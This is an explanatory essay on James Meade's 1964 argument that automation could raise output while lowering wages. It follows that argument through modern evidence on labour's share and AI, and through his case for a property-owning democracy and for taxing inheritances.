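# James Meade on automation and the ownership of property

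## How automation could lower wages while output rises

British economist James Meade's *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964) is a short book about automation, wages and wealth. It grew out of lectures he gave to students in Stockholm in May 1964. He thought automation might raise a country's output while lowering most workers' pay, so that a small number of property owners took nearly all the gain. Of the possible remedies, he most wanted economists to study a change in who owns property.

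Meade (1907–1995) turned to economics as an Oxford student because he thought the mass unemployment of the time "both stupid and wicked". Atkinson and Weale's *James Meade* (2000), a memoir for the British Academy, describes his work in the wartime Cabinet Office, where he and Richard Stone drew up Britain's first full national accounts, and later as professor of political economy at Cambridge. He shared the 1977 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on international economic policy. He believed that an economy needs a working market but that an uncontrolled one is dangerous, and his 1964 argument depends on both beliefs.

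### The wage as a guide and as an income

A price guides people in how to use a thing, and it is also the income of whoever sells that thing. Meade called these the "efficiency" and "distributional" aspects of a price. Economists call a use of resources efficient when no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Prices help to bring this about. A high wage leads employers to use scarce labour sparingly, and a low wage leads them to use plentiful labour freely. But the wage that spreads workers best over the available land and machines may be a miserable one to live on. Meade assumed a government that keeps full employment, restrains monopolies and taxes pollution, so the conflict he had in mind would remain even in a well-run economy.

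Meade's example was Mauritius, which he had studied a few years earlier. Sugar made up 99 per cent of the island's exports, and a few rich families owned the big factories and most of the best land. After malaria was eliminated in 1946–47, the death rate fell from about 44 to 14 per thousand while the birth rate held steady, and Meade calculated that the workforce would grow by half within fifteen years. With so many workers and so little land, efficiency required very low wages. At a low wage, an estate would weed its cane by hand instead of importing herbicide. Dockers would carry the sugar aboard in bags, avoiding the need to spend scarce capital on silos and a deeper harbour. Growers could start planting tea, which needs more workers per acre than sugar but had to compete with tea from Ceylon and East Africa, where wages were lower.

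The sugar wage rose by about 45 per cent between 1956 and 1959, with no change in the cost of living, because the unions wanted a share of the estates' large profits. Meade thought the rise was natural but bad for employment. He then considered the extreme case of a country so crowded that one more worker adds nothing to output. The efficient wage there is zero. At that wage, output is as large as it can be, but all of it goes to the owners of property, who in Mauritius were a few "sugar barons".

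### How new machines could lower the wage

Rich industrial countries face a milder form of the same conflict, which can be explained with two measures of what labour produces. The average product of labour is total output divided by the number of workers. The marginal product is the extra output that an employer gains by taking on one more worker. Competing employers keep hiring until the last worker adds no more than the wage, so when everyone has work the wage equals the marginal product. This is the efficient wage. (In later economics, "efficiency wages" means something different, namely wages that firms set high to get more effort from their staff.) Each worker is paid the marginal product, and the rest of the average product goes to property owners as profits, interest, dividends and rent.

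Meade took automation to mean rapid technical progress with a strong bias towards saving labour. Output per worker on the new machines is high, but a machine of a given cost needs fewer people to run it. Each year some people need jobs, partly because the labour force has grown and partly because firms have scrapped worn-out machinery and let its operators go. Suppose growth adds 2 workers and scrapping releases 10. If the new machines need 13, employers have to bid workers away from other jobs and the wage rises. If the new machines need only 9, the other 3 people must find the next best work, which Meade thought might be running machines that firms had written off as obsolete or doing jobs that need no machine, such as domestic service. This work adds less to output, so employers will offer it only at a lower wage, and since all the workers compete with one another, the wage may have to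 fall for everyone. This can happen even while the total stock of capital is growing.

An invented economy of 100 workers shows how far output and wages can part company.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Average product | 10 | 20 |
| Marginal product, and so the wage | 7 | 6 |
| Total wages | 700 | 600 |
| Property income | 300 | 1,400 |
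| Labour's share of income | 70% | 30% |

Output has doubled and every worker is poorer, but the example is extreme. The wage equals labour's share multiplied by the average product (0.7 × 10 = 7 before, 0.3 × 20 = 6 after). When output per worker doubles, the wage therefore falls only if labour's share more than halves, here to below 35 per cent. If the share had dropped to 40 per cent, the wage would have risen to 8, though property owners would still have taken most of the gain.

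Meade thought it "possible, though not certain" that automation would sharpen the conflict, and he called an absolute fall in wages the extreme case. He considered it more likely that the average product of labour would rise relative to its marginal product, so that a growing share of income would go to property whether or not wages rose.

### From labour's share to the richest 5 per cent

How much a falling labour share matters depends on who receives the property income. Let q be the fraction of total personal income that comes from work, so that 1 − q comes from property. Take some group at the top, and let p be its share of all property income and l its share of all earnings. Its share of total income, i, is then

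i = p(1 − q) + lq

For the richest 5 per cent of the British population in 1959, Meade estimated p at 66 per cent and l at 17 per cent. With q at 85 per cent, which is about what he guessed it was, the group received 0.66 × 0.15 + 0.17 × 0.85, or 24 per cent of all income. If automation lowered q to 75 per cent, the group would receive 29 per cent. Each one-point fall in q raises its share by about half a point, because p exceeds l by 49 points. If q fell to 30 per cent, as in the invented economy above, the group would receive 51 per cent of all income.

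The weakness of this calculation is that it holds p and l fixed while q changes. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, cite Meade for the argument but judge the effect small compared with the actual rise in top incomes. They modelled a second effect, in which automation raises the demand for capital and with it the return on wealth. Existing fortunes then grow faster, so property becomes more concentrated while labour's share is falling. In Meade's notation, p rises as q falls. When they fitted the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980, it produced about three-quarters of the measured increase in inequality at the very top of the income scale. If they are right, Meade's formula understates how much automation could increase inequality.

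Meade thought that if automation cut q drastically, Britain would become "a wealthy edition of Mauritius". A few people would run the automated industries, and everyone else would compete for low-paid work, much of it serving the very rich as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids. He called this the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise", found it "hideous", and set out four possible replacements: a trade union state, a welfare state, a property-owning democracy and a socialist state.

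### What has happened to wages and labour's share

The evidence for Britain is thin, but it does not point to a collapse in q. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) assembled data on the United States and eleven other rich countries, including Britain. In those eleven countries combined, labour's share rose by about 0.06 per cent a year between 1995 and 2021, and real wages grew. Britain's share may have moved differently from the pooled figure, and the data start thirty years after Meade's lectures.

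The American record looks more like what Meade feared. Labour's share of business income fell from a peak of 66.2 per cent in late 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026, Phillips reported in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). In the next quarter it fell to 52.8 per cent, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, while corporate profits rose 9 per cent. Most of the decline has come since early 2000, when the share was still 63.9 per cent, according to Crosby in *A new low for American workers* (2026).

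Yet this is the milder of Meade's two outcomes. If labour's share falls from 66.2 to 53.7 per cent, output per hour has to rise by 23 per cent to keep average hourly pay level, and American output per hour has risen by far more than that since 1960. But this is an average, and Moll and colleagues note that over roughly the last four decades, incomes in the lower half of the American distribution stagnated while those of the top 1 per cent tripled.

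Autor and Kausik go further and argue that a falling labour share has itself helped to raise American wages. A lower share gives workers a smaller fraction of output, but if the share falls because firms have adopted more productive, more capital-intensive methods, output also grows. Which effect is larger depends on how much capital there is per worker. Autor and Kausik estimate that the growth in output outweighs the smaller share in all twelve countries, and that the falling share accounts for about 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. The estimate rests on a model of competitive markets. They acknowledge that wages should fall if labour's share is falling because dominant firms have gained the power to charge more. Economists have not settled how much of the American decline has this cause, so the 16 per cent is best read as what automation would have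 contributed in a competitive economy.

There is even some doubt that the share has fallen. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas pointed to changes in national accounting over the past few decades and to research that finds no decline when the accounting is held constant.

AI can explain little of the decline in workers' share of income so far, whatever its true size. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the record low came before the AI boom had properly begun. In the same article, the economist Gregory Daco says the recent productivity gains also predate AI. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, saw "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI and some evidence that it was adding jobs. He also saw signs that it was replacing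 labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers.

Older kinds of automation offer firmer evidence that the extreme case can occur locally. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises research in which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets that had adopted industrial robots to different degrees. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42 per cent and the proportion of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. Between 1920 and 1940, automatic exchanges similarly took over the work of telephone operators. Most of the operators found other jobs at lower pay, which is close to what Meade meant by the next best use.

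### Why wages have usually risen, and whether that will last

One development that has worked against Meade's extreme case is the creation of new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish automation's displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks from people, from a productivity effect, in which higher output and newly invented tasks increase demand for labour. Meade's displaced workers can only move into existing jobs, operating obsolete machines or working as domestic servants for the rich. He did not allow for occupations that had yet to be invented, which provided much of the employment of the following sixty years.

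The other is the accumulation of capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, explains that a third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, but a pair of hands is worth more where hammers are plentiful. As owners save and invest, the return on capital falls and wages rise. How strongly this protects labour's share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between capital and labour when their relative cost changes. If it is below one, as most estimates suggest, accumulating capital reduces capital's share of income.

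The protection fails if the return on capital stays high, and *Uneven Growth* gives the exact condition. Under competition, a gain in productivity has to go to somebody:

productivity gain = (labour's share × rise in wages) + (capital's share × rise in the cost of hiring capital)

In the textbook model, people save more whenever the return on capital rises, until they have driven it back down. Workers then end up with the whole gain from automation. Moll and colleagues assume that families sometimes lose or spend their fortunes, so saving never pushes the return all the way back down. Suppose automation raises productivity by 2.5 per cent, capital's share is 34.5 per cent, and capital costs 10 per cent more to hire. The more expensive capital then adds 3.45 per cent to costs, which exceeds the productivity gain, so wages have to fall by a little over 1 per cent. In their full numerical example,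 output grows by 11 per cent while average wages are 3 per cent lower in 2020 and still 1 per cent lower in the long run. Meade's extreme case is therefore possible in a modern model with full employment and growing capital. It requires automation that cuts costs only modestly, because much larger savings would leave enough for wages to rise as well.

Most economic models of AI produce the milder outcome, though some workers still lose. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an expansion of AI raises the real wage and lowers labour's share, and the fall in the share holds under a wider range of assumptions than the rise in the wage. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) distinguishes workers whom AI can replace from those whose work complements it. Replaceable workers see their wages fall throughout the transition and recover only once it is complete, while the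 others gain the whole time. The transition could outlast a career, so the recovery may come too late for the workers whose wages fell.

Trammell and Patel consider what happens once robots and AI can do every job, including building more robots. Capital then no longer needs workers, so it can multiply without its return falling much. Its share of income approaches 100 per cent, and the correction that used to protect workers stops operating. This is Meade's Paradise with q close to zero. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the conclusion depends on several large assumptions, including that AI becomes a true substitute for all labour and that the world stays stable enough for fortunes to pass down the generations.

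Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may well rise, perhaps to 60 or 70 per cent, but disputes that labour's share will vanish. Albrecht argues that this would happen only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task, or if the return on capital stayed above what savers require however much capital accumulated. Shortages of land or energy could lower the return. Technical progress could also lower it, because a chip that next year's model will make obsolete has to earn back its cost quickly. The objection has force against a capital share of 100 per cent, but it does little to ease Meade's concern. By his formula, with the 1959 values of p and l, the richest twentieth would receive half of all income if labour's share fell to 30 per cent.

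Wages would not necessarily fall if labour's share of income shrank towards nothing. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell gives the example of Italians, who earn a small part of the world's income but more than they would if they were alone on the planet. Unless robots are better than people at everything by the same proportion, people have something worth trading, and their wages could rise even as their share shrinks. He also thinks it possible that wages will fall to zero.

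Labour's share might hold up if people want things that only people can provide. Imas describes an experiment in which buyers offered much more for an art print by a person than for one by AI, so long as only one copy existed; with 500 copies, the price of the human print dropped sharply. If people tire of machine-made goods faster than machines multiply them, spending will shift towards human company and performance, and labour's share could even rise. Forethought's essay concludes that this is unlikely, because inventors keep creating new machine-made goods to want, and an hour spent with a human entertainer is an hour not spent on something machine-made that may by then be far better. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation now come to less than 0.6 per cent of American output. Meade's butlers and footmen also belong to this human sector, and their pay would depend on how many people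 competed for the posts and how many owners could afford to fill them.

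## Why Meade thought higher wages and transfers were not enough

If automation pushes wages down, the most direct response is to forbid the fall. In what Meade called a trade union state, unions or the law keep the real wage (what the pay will buy) above the efficient wage. A welfare state leaves wages alone and taxes the incomes of the rich to raise those of the poor. Meade thought the welfare state was a much better policy but did not go far enough.

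### Holding wages above the efficient level

A wage floor does little harm in a fully automated plant. If each machine needs a fixed number of attendants, higher wages lower the owner's profit but hardly change the number of jobs per machine. The harm occurs in trades where employers can manage with fewer people, or where wages make up most of the cost. Suppose wages are 5 per cent of costs in an automated factory and 80 per cent in a laundry. A 20 per cent pay rise then adds 1 per cent to the factory's costs and 16 per cent to the laundry's. Customers switch to machine-made goods, labour-intensive trades shrink, and the total demand for labour falls. Meade expected personal services to suffer most.

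If the wage floor covers only the automated industries, the people who get jobs there gain and the owners lose some profit. Other workers may also lose, because any jobs the protected industries cut will leave more people competing for unprotected work, where pay is already extremely low. Their loss depends on how many protected jobs disappear. Where machines need a fixed crew, few jobs would disappear, and the protected workers' gain would come almost entirely out of profits.

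A floor under real wages across the whole economy would protect everyone who still had a job, but it would harm owners and the people it put out of work. To make the floor effective, a government would have to accept this unemployment instead of expanding total spending to prevent it. The governments of Meade's day did expand spending when unions pushed up money wages faster than marginal productivity rose. Prices then rose too, and real wages ended up no higher than full employment allowed.

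A society could instead share out the work by limiting hours, by keeping some people out of the labour market (Meade's examples were the young, the old and married women), or by letting unions insist on more staff than a job needs. Meade preferred this to mass unemployment because it could raise workers' incomes relative to owners' without creating an underclass. But he suggested that "unemployment-sharing" might be a better name for it. A decorator on short hours might want to paint another worker's house for a modest fee that the other worker would be happy to pay, but the rules would stop them. This objection is weaker if people want the free time, and strongest for those whom the rules shut out of work altogether.

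All of this assumes that employers were already paying the full marginal product. Meade had set aside the possibility that they have the power to pay less. An employer with few local rivals may have to offer higher pay to attract one more worker, and then give existing staff the same raise. It therefore hires fewer people and pays them less than they add to output. Under a legal minimum wage, one more worker costs only that wage, so the employer has less reason to limit hiring, and up to a point pay can rise without reducing employment.

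American evidence suggests that moderate minimum wages do little damage to employment. Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs*, studied 138 increases in state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016 and found that the number of low-paid jobs hardly changed over the following five years. Some jobs were lost in industries that compete with distant producers, such as manufacturing, but there was little sign of losses in local services, where Meade's argument implies they should occur. One explanation is employers' power over wages, and another is that restaurants and shops passed the cost on to their customers.

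The objection is weaker once the marginal product has fallen. In the invented economy of 100 workers, automation lowers it from 7 to 6. If powerful employers were paying only 5, a minimum wage of 6 would correct the underpayment. A minimum of 7 would restore the old wage, but employers would cut jobs because the last workers would add less than they were paid. Curbing employers' power raises the wage to the marginal product, but the gain from automation goes to property owners. The American minimums were at most 59 per cent of the median wage, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a minimum high enough to give workers much of that gain.

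### What taxes and transfers can do

A welfare state can leave the wage at 6, which keeps the laundry open, and use taxes to top up the workers' incomes. Meade considered this a "great and decisive advantage" over a wage floor. His first objection was that equalising incomes substantially by this means alone would require exceptionally progressive income taxes, which would weaken people's incentives to work, save, innovate and take risks. He was sure there would be some loss but thought its size debatable.

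The tax needed depends on what the transfers are meant to achieve. In the invented economy, a tax of about 7 per cent on property income would make up what workers lose through automation. Restoring their old 70 per cent share of output would take a tax of 57 per cent, assuming owners keep investing as before. Meade's worry about incentives therefore applies mainly to sharing out the gain, since a small tax is enough to keep workers from becoming poorer.

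High taxes on top salaries may also do less harm than Meade feared. In *Power, Predistribution, and Social Justice* (2019), the political philosopher Martin O'Neill describes a model by Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva in which senior managers' pay depends on how hard they bargain. When tax takes most of a pay rise, managers have less reason to bargain for one. Some of the apparent loss of effort is then only reduced bargaining, and the money stays with other employees, customers or shareholders. But the model concerns salaries, and in Meade's automated economy most income would come from property.

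### The argument from power and security

Meade's other objection was that a welfare state could equalise incomes and still leave property in a few hands. His argument has four premises:

1. People with property can live on it for a time, so they can afford to turn down an employer's terms or an official's.
2. People without property need an unbroken income, and they can get it only by working for an employer or by qualifying for a payment from a public authority.
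3. Being able to refuse gives a person bargaining strength, security and independence.
4. Taxes and transfers can equalise incomes without equalising property.

Meade thought that equal incomes could coexist with very unequal power and status, and that this was bad in itself. He compared two people with the same net income of £1,000, one with no property and the other with £10,000 of it. If the owner lost the whole income, they could keep up the same spending for ten years by spending the property's value. The kind of property matters, though. A house protects its owner from a landlord, but the owner can't use it to buy food during a strike without selling it or borrowing against it.

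The premise about people without property is the weakest. It fits someone who must satisfy an official to receive a benefit, but an unconditional income has no such test. O'Neill cites the philosopher Karl Widerquist, who defends a basic income because it gives people "the power to say 'no'". If the payment is high enough to live on, recipients can refuse a bad job, and employers have to offer better terms. Public services can have a similar effect. Where health insurance comes with a job, a family may lose its medical cover when a worker leaves a bad employer, and a tax-funded health service removes that risk. Meade himself wanted the state to pay every citizen a social dividend, though he wanted to fund it with income from public property.

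An income is less flexible than a capital sum. The owner of £10,000 can spend all of it on training or on starting a business. Someone who has only the £500 a year that this sum would earn at 5 per cent interest must find a lender first.

Property might also be safer than a transfer, which the government can cut in its next budget, though owners depend on the law too. O'Neill draws here on Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel, who argue that the legal system, including taxes, defines what belongs to whom. Governments can tax savings or let inflation erode them, and Meade's own programme required them to tax large fortunes. Property chiefly protects people against the discretion of officials. An official can stop one claimant's benefit over a missed appointment, but normally cannot take one saver's money without going through a court. An unconditional income also removes most of that discretion. Its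 recipients would still face the risk that a future government cuts the payment for everyone. Some savings would cushion them against that, but would not guarantee their security.

Meade's remedies also need heavy taxes, on gifts, inheritances and large holdings of wealth. Arrow (2015), in *Which inequalities matter and which taxes are appropriate?*, points out that an annual wealth tax of 2 per cent takes about 40 per cent of the income from property that yields 5 per cent. Meade admitted that such taxes could discourage work and risk-taking, because one reason to earn a lot is to build up a fortune to leave to one's children. He claimed only that they would do less damage than taxes on income. That may well be right, but it makes his complaint about incentives a matter of degree, so the case for changing ownership rests mainly on power and security.

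### Rawls on welfare-state capitalism

The American philosopher John Rawls made a related case in *Justice as Fairness* (2001). He held that "welfare-state capitalism" could not be just, however generous its benefits, because it leaves control of the economy, and of much of political life, in few hands and does too little for equality of opportunity. In his view, it also guarantees the poor a minimum but does not require inequalities to work to their benefit, a requirement he called the difference principle.

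Some of these charges are stronger than others. O'Neill argued in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy* (2009) that a welfare state could keep money out of politics by regulating campaign finance and funding parties publicly, which Rawls supported. It could also promote equal opportunity through inheritance taxes and good schools, without spreading the ownership of firms. O'Neill thinks the difference principle gives Rawls his best argument, because Rawls applied it to positions of authority and the social basis of self-respect as well as to money. If a small elite made every decision about investment and production, transfers could equalise incomes, but the elite would still decide what jobs existed and who gave the orders.

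Meade's remedy has a gap when judged by his own argument about power. He expected citizens to pool their modest properties in investment trusts and insurance companies, where specialists would choose the investments. Ownership would be equal, but a small group would still make the decisions. *Social Justice and Economic Systems* (O'Neill, 2022) therefore treats who owns firms and who has a say in running them as separate questions. Widespread ownership can give workers the security to leave a job without giving them any say in how the firm is run.

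Rawls took a good deal from Meade, including the distinction between the two functions of prices, and cited him whenever he introduced "property-owning democracy". But Rawls had already discussed the idea in an unpublished lecture of 1951 or 1952, more than a decade before Meade's book. Rawls thought a just society would have either a property-owning democracy or a "liberal socialism" with socially owned firms, whereas Meade wanted both at once, "to supplement rather than to replace" the welfare state. O'Neill regards Rawls's version as a distortion and calls his picture of the welfare state a "straw man". Postwar Sweden and Britain did far more than top up low incomes; their investment in education, for example, spread earning power before anyone entered the labour market.

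### Redistribution and "predistribution"

In 2011 the political scientist Jacob Hacker introduced the word "predistribution" into this debate. He used it for "the way in which the market distributes its rewards in the first place", as opposed to taxes and benefits that alter the result. His examples were the rules on finance, trade unions and executive pay. He argued that relying too heavily on redistribution provokes a backlash from taxpayers. In 2012 Ed Miliband, then leader of the British Labour Party, took up the idea, and O'Neill and Williamson (2012), in *The Promise of Predistribution*, welcomed it as potentially powerful even though its name isn't catchy.

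*Piketty, Meade and Predistribution* (O'Neill, 2015) described Meade's plan to spread private property and build up public property as "capital predistribution". O'Neill wrote the paper for a symposium on Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, a history of wealth and income best known for proposing a global wealth tax. He argued that transfers treat the symptoms of inequality, while changing who owns property treats its cause. He did not want to abandon transfers, and he stressed that Meade had not either. In a 2014 interview with O'Neill, Piketty had already conceded that his book probably placed "too much emphasis on progressive taxation" and too little on new forms of property.

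Piketty (2016), in *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution*, agreed with most of this but called the opposition between the two approaches "largely misguided". A progressive tax on inheritance or wealth belongs to both, because it raises money to share out and narrows the gap in what people own before they next enter the market. It also obliges the rich to disclose what they own, and without that information, Piketty argues, neither workers on company boards nor new forms of ownership can achieve much.

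O'Neill later came to a similar view. He tried several ways of sorting policies into the two categories and concluded that none works, because a cash payment can change bargaining power just as a trade union law can. He now uses "predistribution" to mean the aim of spreading power within markets and making people less dependent on them. A generous unconditional income serves that aim by strengthening people who own little, so Meade's argument supports it too. But unless the taxes that pay for it also break up the largest fortunes, their owners will keep the power that Meade objected to.

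## How private property could be spread more equally

Meade's property-owning democracy involved both breaking up the largest fortunes and helping people with little property to acquire more. He began by imagining that a magic wand had already divided all property equally. In the invented economy of 100 workers, automation lowers the wage to 6 and raises total property income to 1,400. With equal ownership, each worker would receive 14 from property on top of the wage. Someone who gave up paid work would still have 14, more than the average worker produced before automation. Any one worker could therefore afford to stop, but they could not all stop at once, because the property income depends on other people working.

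Work would become "rather more a matter of personal choice". Employers would have to pay very well for unpleasant jobs, and people who preferred to write or paint could live on less "without starving in a garret". Meade also expected personal services such as acting, dancing and athletics to flourish, but not domestic service such as a butler's. Many of the performers would work part-time, and their audiences would have the same income and status as they did.

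### From Conservative slogan to egalitarian programme

The phrase "property-owning democracy" came from the political right. Tomé (2025), in *O que é democracia de cidadãos-proprietários?*, credits it to Noel Skelton, a Conservative MP who in 1923 wanted an answer to socialism that would appeal to a mass working-class electorate. Skelton proposed profit-sharing, small farms and agricultural co-operatives. He also wanted referendums that could overturn any act of Parliament threatening private property. Anthony Eden made the phrase famous at the party's 1946 conference.

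In the 1950s a group of Labour "revisionists", who doubted that nationalisation was the only way to achieve equality, adopted the phrase and changed its meaning. While Conservatives wanted more people to own something, the revisionists wanted people to own roughly similar amounts, which meant taxing large fortunes as well as encouraging small ones. Tomé finds the first glimpse of their programme in a 1948 memorandum Meade wrote for Labour's research department. Margaret Thatcher's governments returned to the Conservative version in the 1980s, selling council houses to their tenants and shares in privatised firms to the public.

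The historian Jackson, in *Property-Owning Democracy*, traces the egalitarian version back further, to republican thinkers of the late eighteenth century. He concludes that its history should make people hesitate to offer it as a clear practical alternative to socialism or the welfare state. Meade would largely have agreed, since he wanted to combine all three.

### How concentrated property was, and is

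Meade thought the inequality of ownership in Britain "really fantastic", even after half a century of decline.

| Share of personal wealth owned by | 1911–13 | 1936–38 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 69% | 56% | 42% |
| Richest 5% | 87% | 79% | 75% |
| Richest 10% | 92% | 88% | 83% |

The share of wealth held by the richest had probably fallen further than Meade knew. Alvaredo, Atkinson and Morelli (2018), in *Top wealth shares in the UK over more than a century*, reconstructed the figures from tax records of what people left when they died. Their series is close to Meade's for the years before the Second World War, but for 1960 it puts the richest 5 per cent's share of all wealth at 59 per cent instead of 75. The two series cover different populations, which may explain part of the gap. The share of the richest 1 per cent kept falling until about 1980, when it reached some 16 per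 cent, and most of this long fall happened in peacetime. By 2012 the share had risen to about 20 per cent.

More recently, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated from a household survey that in 2020–22 the richest 1 per cent of households in Great Britain held 10 per cent of all wealth, the richest tenth held 41 per cent and the poorer half held 9 per cent. These shares are lower partly because the survey counts private pensions, which are more evenly spread than most other assets. They are also uncertain. The ONS reported in *Household total wealth in Great Britain* (2025) that the survey had temporarily lost its official accreditation because of concerns about quality. In *Before the fall* (2025), Broome and Kanabar use the same survey but put the richest tenth's share at about half, where they think it has stayed since the 1980s.

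Surveys also tend to miss the very rich. The Fairness Foundation's *measuring the wealth gap* added the fortunes in the *Sunday Times* Rich List to the 2018–20 survey, and the top 1 per cent's share rose from 15 to 25 per cent. Definitions matter less. In *Measuring top wealth shares in the UK*, Advani, Summers and Tarrant (2025) varied how they measured total wealth and its distribution, and got shares between 14.4 and 16.5 per cent for 2016–18. All these estimates are well below the 42 per cent in Meade's table.

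Yet most of this newer property does not give its owners the independence Meade wanted it to. Pensions made up 42 per cent of household wealth in 2016–18 and housing another 35 per cent (Adam 2026, *Wealth inequality*). Neither is much help to a forty-year-old worker who wants to leave a bad job. Business assets matter most to people with more than £5 million, so business ownership is still far more concentrated than home ownership.

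### Why fortunes grow at different rates

To explain why ownership was so unequal, Meade asked how fast a person's property grows. Let K be the property, V the rate of return on it, E the owner's earnings and S the fraction of income saved. The yearly growth rate, k, is then

k = S(E + VK)/K = SE/K + SV

The first term, SE/K, is saving out of earnings as a proportion of the property a person already owns. It is large for small fortunes and almost zero for huge ones. The second, SV, is saving out of property income, and it is larger for anyone who earns a higher return or saves a larger fraction of income. Suppose two people each earn £30,000, and one owns £50,000 while the other owns £5 million. Earnings equal 60% of the first person's property and 0.6% of the second's.

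| | Growth of £50,000 | Growth of £5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Both earn a 4% return and save 10% of income | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| Returns are 2% and 8%; both save 10% | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| Returns are 2% and 8%; they save 2% and 50% | 1.2% | 4.3% |

Higher returns help the larger fortune, but in this example they are not enough on their own to outweigh the effect of earnings. The large fortune pulls ahead only when its owner also saves much more, which is easy for the millionaire, who still has £215,000 a year to spend after saving half. Capital gains can have the same effect without any decision to save, because an owner who leaves them alone has in effect saved the whole amount. Broome and Kanabar estimate that rising asset prices accounted for three-fifths of the increase in the average British family's wealth between 2018–20 and 2020–22.

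Meade thought that the rich earned higher returns because they had better advice and could spread their risks. His evidence was that the top 5 per cent owned 75 per cent of property but received 92 per cent of the income from it. (The 66 per cent in his income formula is lower because it ranks people by total income.) Taken literally, these figures mean that their property yielded almost four times as much per pound as everyone else's, but he warned that the two figures were not strictly comparable. Norwegian tax records provide better evidence. Using twelve years of these records, Andreas Fagereng, Luigi Guiso and colleagues found in a 2020 study that returns rise with wealth and differ between people even within the same class of asset. British data for 1995–2011 show a similar pattern. Excluding housing, the richest 1 per cent earned an average return of roughly 5.5 per cent a year, compared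 with about 4.3 per cent for the richest tenth as a whole.

In an appendix, Meade followed the process over the long run. If wages grow faster than a fortune can grow from its own income alone, starting differences fade, and people with the same savings habits end up with property in proportion to their earnings. If wages grow more slowly, property income outgrows earnings without limit and starting differences never disappear. He thought the first case "very likely" so long as labour's share of income stayed constant, but automation threatens to reduce that share. By lowering earnings relative to property, it would weaken the main force that lets small fortunes catch up, so his equation supports the finding of Moll and colleagues that automation can make property itself more concentrated.

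Rising asset prices also weaken that force. In 2006–08 the gap in wealth per adult between the richest tenth and the middle of the distribution was about 38 times typical full-time earnings. Broome and Kanabar calculate that it had grown to 52 times by 2020–22, although the richest tenth's share of wealth had hardly changed. Higher interest rates have since reduced total household wealth, so the gap may now be smaller.

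Families then pass these fortunes on. The rich tend to marry the rich. If people married at random, the richest heirs would nearly always marry someone poorer, and large fortunes would shrink relative to the rest with each generation. Fortunes also stay more concentrated when they are divided among fewer children. Meade thought luck played a large part too, as when Henry Ford had the right idea in the right place. Meade could not say how much each of these factors mattered, and he complained that economists had hardly studied the question.

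### Taxing what people receive

A government can intervene most easily when property is inherited. In 1964, Britain's estate duty ranged from 1 per cent on estates of £5,000 to 80 per cent on those above £1 million, but the rich could avoid much of it by giving their property away before they died. Meade wanted to tax lifetime gifts the same way as bequests and compared four ways of setting the rate.

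| The rate depends on | How a donor can reduce the tax | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the whole estate | Choosing different heirs makes no difference | Gives no reason to spread property |
| The size of each gift or bequest | Make many small ones | The recipients may already be rich |
| The recipient's wealth, including the gift | Choose people who own little | Penalises recipients who have saved |
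| All the recipient has ever been given or inherited | Choose people who have received little | Self-made millionaires pay no more than the poor |

Meade chose to tax each person on the running total of the gifts and inheritances they had received. This encourages donors to spread their property but does not discourage future heirs from working and saving. Donors also gain nothing by passing on a fortune in instalments, since the tax office adds them up. Officials need only a register of gifts, whereas a tax based on the recipient's wealth requires them to value everything the recipient owns. Meade accepted that taxing by the recipient's wealth would equalise property more, and that it might be simpler in a country that already valued everyone's property each year for a wealth tax.

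The only scale he worked out in detail was for that more equalising version. If B is the gift or bequest and K is what the recipient already owns, the rate of tax is

T = (B + K)/(B + C)

with C set at £100,000 (well over £1 million in today's money) and a maximum rate of 90 per cent. The state waives the first £1,000 of duty. Someone with nothing who inherits £100,000 faces a rate of 100,000/200,000, or 50 per cent, and so pays £49,000. An heir who already has £50,000 faces 75 per cent and pays £74,000. But if the donor leaves £10,000 each to ten people who own nothing, the formula gives about £909 on each bequest, which is below the waiver, and nobody pays anything. Few taxes offer so large a reward for generosity.

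The case for taxing receipts is stronger in Britain today. Adam reports that inheritance is growing relative to income. He also notes that wealth differs between people partly because of age and timing, so a tax on holdings falls hardest on those who wait longest between earning money and spending it. A tax on lifetime receipts avoids this because it ignores what people have saved from their own pay.

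Ireland's Capital Acquisitions Tax resembles the tax Meade preferred. It adds up the gifts and inheritances a person has received since December 1991 and charges 33 per cent on the total above a threshold. Under the thresholds set in October 2024, a child can receive €400,000 from their parents tax-free. If the parents pass on €1 million, the child owes €198,000, whether the money comes all at once or over twenty years. The Irish tax shows that the register is practicable, but its incentives are quite different from those Meade intended. The rate does not rise with the amount, and the tax-free threshold for gifts from someone outside the family is only €20,000, so a millionaire's bequest to a poor stranger is usually taxed more than the same bequest to an only child.

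### Building up small fortunes

Taxing large fortunes does not by itself create small ones. Meade proposed pooled investment funds that would let small savers buy shares and so earn a higher return on their savings. He also favoured giving employees shares in their firms and letting council tenants buy their homes in instalments. Workers who hold shares in their own firm lose both their jobs and those savings if it fails, a risk that pooled funds avoid.

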